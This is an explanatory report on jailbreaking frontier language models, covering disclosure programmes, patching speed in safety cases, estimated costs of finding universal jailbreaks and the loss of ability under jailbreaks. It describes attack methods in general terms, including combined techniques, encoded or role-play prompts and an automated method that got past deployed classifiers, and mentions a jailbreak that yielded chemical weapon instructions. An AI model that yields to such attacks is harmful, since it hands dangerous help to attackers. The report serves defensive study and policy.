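Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google has said that a reporting programme is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, noting that some methods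 can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from approved researchers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also rate the severity of each report themselves, using unpublished criteria, and have a reason to rate it low.

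Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before it is patched lets anyone use it. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software usually wait a limited time, often a few months, before publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to adopt the same practice. Researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak was patched or a deadline passed. They could also tell governments and other affected companies immediately.

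After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a programme along these lines. Anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The programme pays nothing and does not cover weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that cybersecurity got the more open arrangement because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk.

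They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports year-round, grade them by a published standard and notify every affected company at once. Software security has had such a body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, though companies can choose whether to respond.

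Open-weight models are harder to fit into such a system, because a waiting period can't protect copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI reports flaws to developers when the developers can fix them. Otherwise, it shares its findings more widely so that people who use or regulate the model know about the risk.

### Patching speed in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. Since developers expect some jailbreaks to succeed, the argument for a hosted model may rest partly on how quickly they can find and fix them. For example, Anthropic's case for Fable 5 combined safeguards meant to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive with monitoring meant to catch successful ones. The company keeps customer data for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks.

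A simple formula shows how speed enters the argument:

average number of working jailbreaks = new jailbreaks per year × average lifespan in years

The lifespan starts when an attacker first has the jailbreak, not when the developer hears about it. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers find four universal jailbreaks a year, that the developer takes 50 days on average to learn of each one, and that fixing it takes another 10. If the discoveries come at random times, at least one jailbreak works for the following share of the year:

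| Change | Average lifespan | Average number working | Share of the year with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 0.66 | 48% |
| Fixing takes half as long | 55 days | 0.60 | 45% |
| Learning of it takes half as long | 35 days | 0.38 | 32% |

In this example, better reporting and monitoring reduce the risk much more than faster patching does. A patch barely shortens the lifespan if attackers can get round it by rewording the prompt, because the method still works. The formula should use the method's lifespan, unless attackers need a long time to make a new prompt.

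The formula also gives equal weight to every day of exposure. For harms that need continual access, such as a long series of cyberattacks, a quick patch prevents most of the damage. But someone who needs only one set of instructions may get it within an hour, and a later patch can't undo that. A safety case for that kind of misuse has to rely mainly on making jailbreaks rare, and for an open-weight model it can't rely on patching at all.

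Outsiders do not yet have the data to apply the formula to most models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearinghouse publish, for each model, how many jailbreaks people report, how serious they are and how long the developer takes to fix them.

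## What it costs to jailbreak current models

Developers can patch individual jailbreaks, but attackers keep finding new ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. A yes-or-no test would give all these systems the same result, even if one took ten minutes to break and another took a day. Measuring the time, money and expertise needed to break each system shows how they differ and gives some idea of who could carry out the attack.

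If an attacker keeps making independent attempts until one works, then

average cost = cost of one attempt / chance that one attempt succeeds

In the earlier worked example, ordinary sampling produced a harmful answer in at most 0.043% of replies, and forcing the opening words raised this to 50%. At an assumed price of one cent per reply, the first harmful answer would cost at least $23 on average with ordinary sampling and two cents with a forced opening. A yes-or-no test would count both methods as successful attacks. The $23 excludes the work of finding one harmful answer among about 2,300 replies.

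### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies gave three comparisons, all in rough figures.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Other harms and biological misuse, on one model | 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

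The first row covers biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The two attacks worked about equally well once the testers had found them. The UK government described the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, but the figure comes from comparing two unnamed models on one subject, and the institute says that progress has not been universal.

The testers broke the older model in 10 minutes partly because they used a public attack. They would presumably have needed longer to invent it themselves. Anyone who learned the technique that took 7 hours to find could probably repeat it much faster, until the developer patched it. The figures measure how long a skilled team needs to find a working attack with the knowledge available at the time.

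Davies attributes the gains mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and additional safety training. The second row of the table supports this, because general ability can't explain a 30-fold difference between two subjects on the same model. In a competition the institute ran with the company Grey Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Their scores on a science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness, according to the published summary of Davies's talk. The summary also describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

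In February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an automated method had defeated the strongest deployed classifiers with a few hundred dollars' worth of queries. Developing the method took considerable expertise, and companies could make it harder to use by banning accounts that repeatedly trigger their classifiers. A model can therefore rank differently by the dollars needed to run an attack than by the expert hours needed to develop one.

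### FAR.AI's price list

In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) estimated the cost of jailbreaking four companies' models. It defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosive threats, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each. Half of the requests asked for specific technical information that has little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful aim more openly.

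The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Software generated 1,000 random combinations of them, and one experienced tester chose another 500. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each one on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half were tested on a set of 24, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72.

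Three automated judges scored every response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and a response counted as a successful attack only if it passed all three. On 600 human-labelled responses, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
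|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The zeros probably aren't due to missed jailbreaks. In pilot tests, people read 100 randomly chosen responses from each of two earlier models by the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review found no successful jailbreaks.

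The $14,000 is a statistical estimate based on a random search that found no universal jailbreaks. If a fraction q of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random tries would be about e^(−1000q). This chance falls to 5% when q is 0.3%, so a higher share is unlikely, and an attacker searching in the same way would need to try more than 300 combinations on average. Timm and colleagues converted this kind of limit into dollars, and they give the same limit for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random search also found nothing. The figure therefore mostly reflects how much they searched, and can't be used to compare the strength of the unbroken models.

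The full results do not support FAR.AI's claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested. A jailbreak that was universal in only one domain counted towards the $58, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

### What the dollar figure omits

The $58 figure is the money spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Many of these could be variations on one idea, and an attacker would also have to pay to check that a jailbreak is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of about 100 test requests to confirm each promising candidate. They put the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain, with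 biology again the exception.

The estimate also depends on how the attacker tests candidates. Giving every candidate the full reliability test, without a cheap trial first, would raise the cost for Grok to between $719 and $954. The ranking of the models by cost stayed the same under all the assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried, so it is more reliable than the dollar figures.

Both estimates cover only the cost of the queries and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and collection of techniques. Someone starting from nothing would have to build them, and might lose accounts in the process.

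An expert can find universal jailbreaks in far fewer attempts than a random search. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Expert and random attacks did best in the same domains, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively. Even the expert found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

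The tests also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. An attacker who used one might find a jailbreak for Fable 5 for less than $14,000. The institute's February result shows that such a search can take few queries, although it involved earlier safeguards.

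Finding a jailbreak also costs more than using one. The first attacker pays for the search, but once the prompt is published, other people can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

#### One-off successes and individual claims

A model with no known universal jailbreak can still give some harmful answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, a month before the leaderboard, reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to answer 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three judge models checked each apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but enough succeeded that overall averages are too reassuring, according to the paper.

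These results are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros because a technique that worked on half the requests in a domain would not count as universal. Such a technique could still give someone the one answer they needed, but it would be much less useful for a project that depends on dozens of answers.

Individual jailbreakers' announcements are harder to assess. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that one hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. The claim remains unproven. Davies points out that a post showing one harmful response can make a model look easy to break even if its defences on the most dangerous subjects are strong.

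### Changes since July 2026

FAR.AI's July prices are older than GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and don't necessarily apply to these models. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, for example, the number of universal biology jailbreaks among the expert's combinations fell from ten to none, but the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on the newer model. Timm and colleagues also gave the four companies their full results before publication, so some of the July jailbreaks may no longer work.

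Safeguards can also become less strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. FAR.AI tested the stricter version. The change did not necessarily make the model easier to jailbreak, since many of the removed blocks may have stopped only harmless questions.

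In their own figures, the companies mostly compare a new model with the one before it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 12 attempts against Astra and two to three against Sol.

Yet GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI presents the 91.5% as a result of better training, so its test probably measures the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI attacked the complete service, including its classifiers. The tests also used different requests and attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

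OpenAI's later models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages better than GPT-5.6 Sol did at every attack budget OpenAI tested, according to *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (Bao, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's system card.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The versions had the same underlying model but different safeguards. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards refused throughout.

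A user of the finished service would not have noticed the weakness, because the other safeguards compensated for it. An attacker who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance from the early version. The screening test shows whether the model refuses, but not how hard it is to jailbreak.

Anyone quoting a price also has to specify which safeguards are in place. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, like the pair before them, are the same model with different safeguards, so the cost of jailbreaking one would be a poor guide to the cost of jailbreaking the other.

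Defending a model can cost far more than attacking it, because the defender has to look for many weaknesses and an attacker needs only one. OpenAI says it searched automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours (about 80 years) of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, not counting staff, outside testers or the safeguards themselves.

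### What a jailbreak yields

A successful jailbreak may produce worse answers than the model would normally give. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. It can arise because the model has to follow complicated instructions or decode a disguised question as well as answer it. If the tax were large, a jailbreak could get past every safeguard and still give the attacker unreliable answers.

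In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic measured the tax on five Claude models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. They calculated the tax as

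(normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The average jailbreak tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. On all five tests, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at that setting scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

The difference arose partly because nineteen of the jailbreaks disguised the text with a code, and Opus 4.5 could read some codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. The other jailbreaks, such as those that used role-play, reduced the performance of every model above Haiku by less than 10% on average.

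Multiple-choice scores can make the tax look smaller than it is, because guessing on a four-option test gives about 25%. A model that drops from 60% to 40% has lost a third of its score by the formula above, but more than half of its advantage over guessing, which falls from 35 points to 15.

The tax was also higher on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on difficult science questions and 12.0% on questions that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment, a smaller group of jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 40% on average on a task that required it to act over several steps. A real project to build a weapon would probably be more like that task than like a quiz, so the 7.7% may understate the loss. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to count on the tax in a safety case, and a company that sells these models has little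 reason to exaggerate how useful a jailbroken one is.

Their most worrying result is that the strongest attack, the institute's automated method from February, got past Anthropic's classifiers with little loss of accuracy. On the three models that Anthropic protected with classifiers, it got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Those percentages count exchanges that the classifier failed to block, which could include some that the model itself refused. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier. Some complicated codes did, but they reduced accuracy by about a third.

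Timm and colleagues' prices are for detailed, relevant answers, but they did not check whether those answers were correct. An attacker without training might be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. The institute similarly warns that its hours do not show whether a novice could use the information.

### Two readings of the same record

One reading is that attackers keep winning. By December 2025 the institute had broken every system it tested, and two months later it automated an attack on the strongest classifiers. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that researchers consistently find ways round companies' safeguards. The falling jailbreak tax strengthens this reading, because attackers gain more from each success against a more capable model.

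The other reading is that well-defended models keep getting harder to jailbreak. A search that took 10 minutes on one model took over 7 hours on another released six months later, and tests of 1,500 combinations of known techniques found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, and say other companies could adopt the same publicly described methods.

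Both readings fit the evidence, because a defence can become much more expensive to break without becoming unbreakable. How much the higher cost deters attackers depends on who they are. Seven hours of an expert's work, at an assumed $100 an hour, costs about $700, and even $14,000 is little for a government or a large criminal group. A person acting alone with no experience of jailbreaking could find the expertise harder to get than the money.

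Attackers can also choose which model to jailbreak, so if several are capable enough for a task, the cheapest one to jailbreak sets the cost. In July 2026, raising the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 from $14,000 to $1 million would have made no difference to someone who could get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58. Stronger safeguards on the leading models mainly prevent misuse of abilities that more weakly defended models lack.
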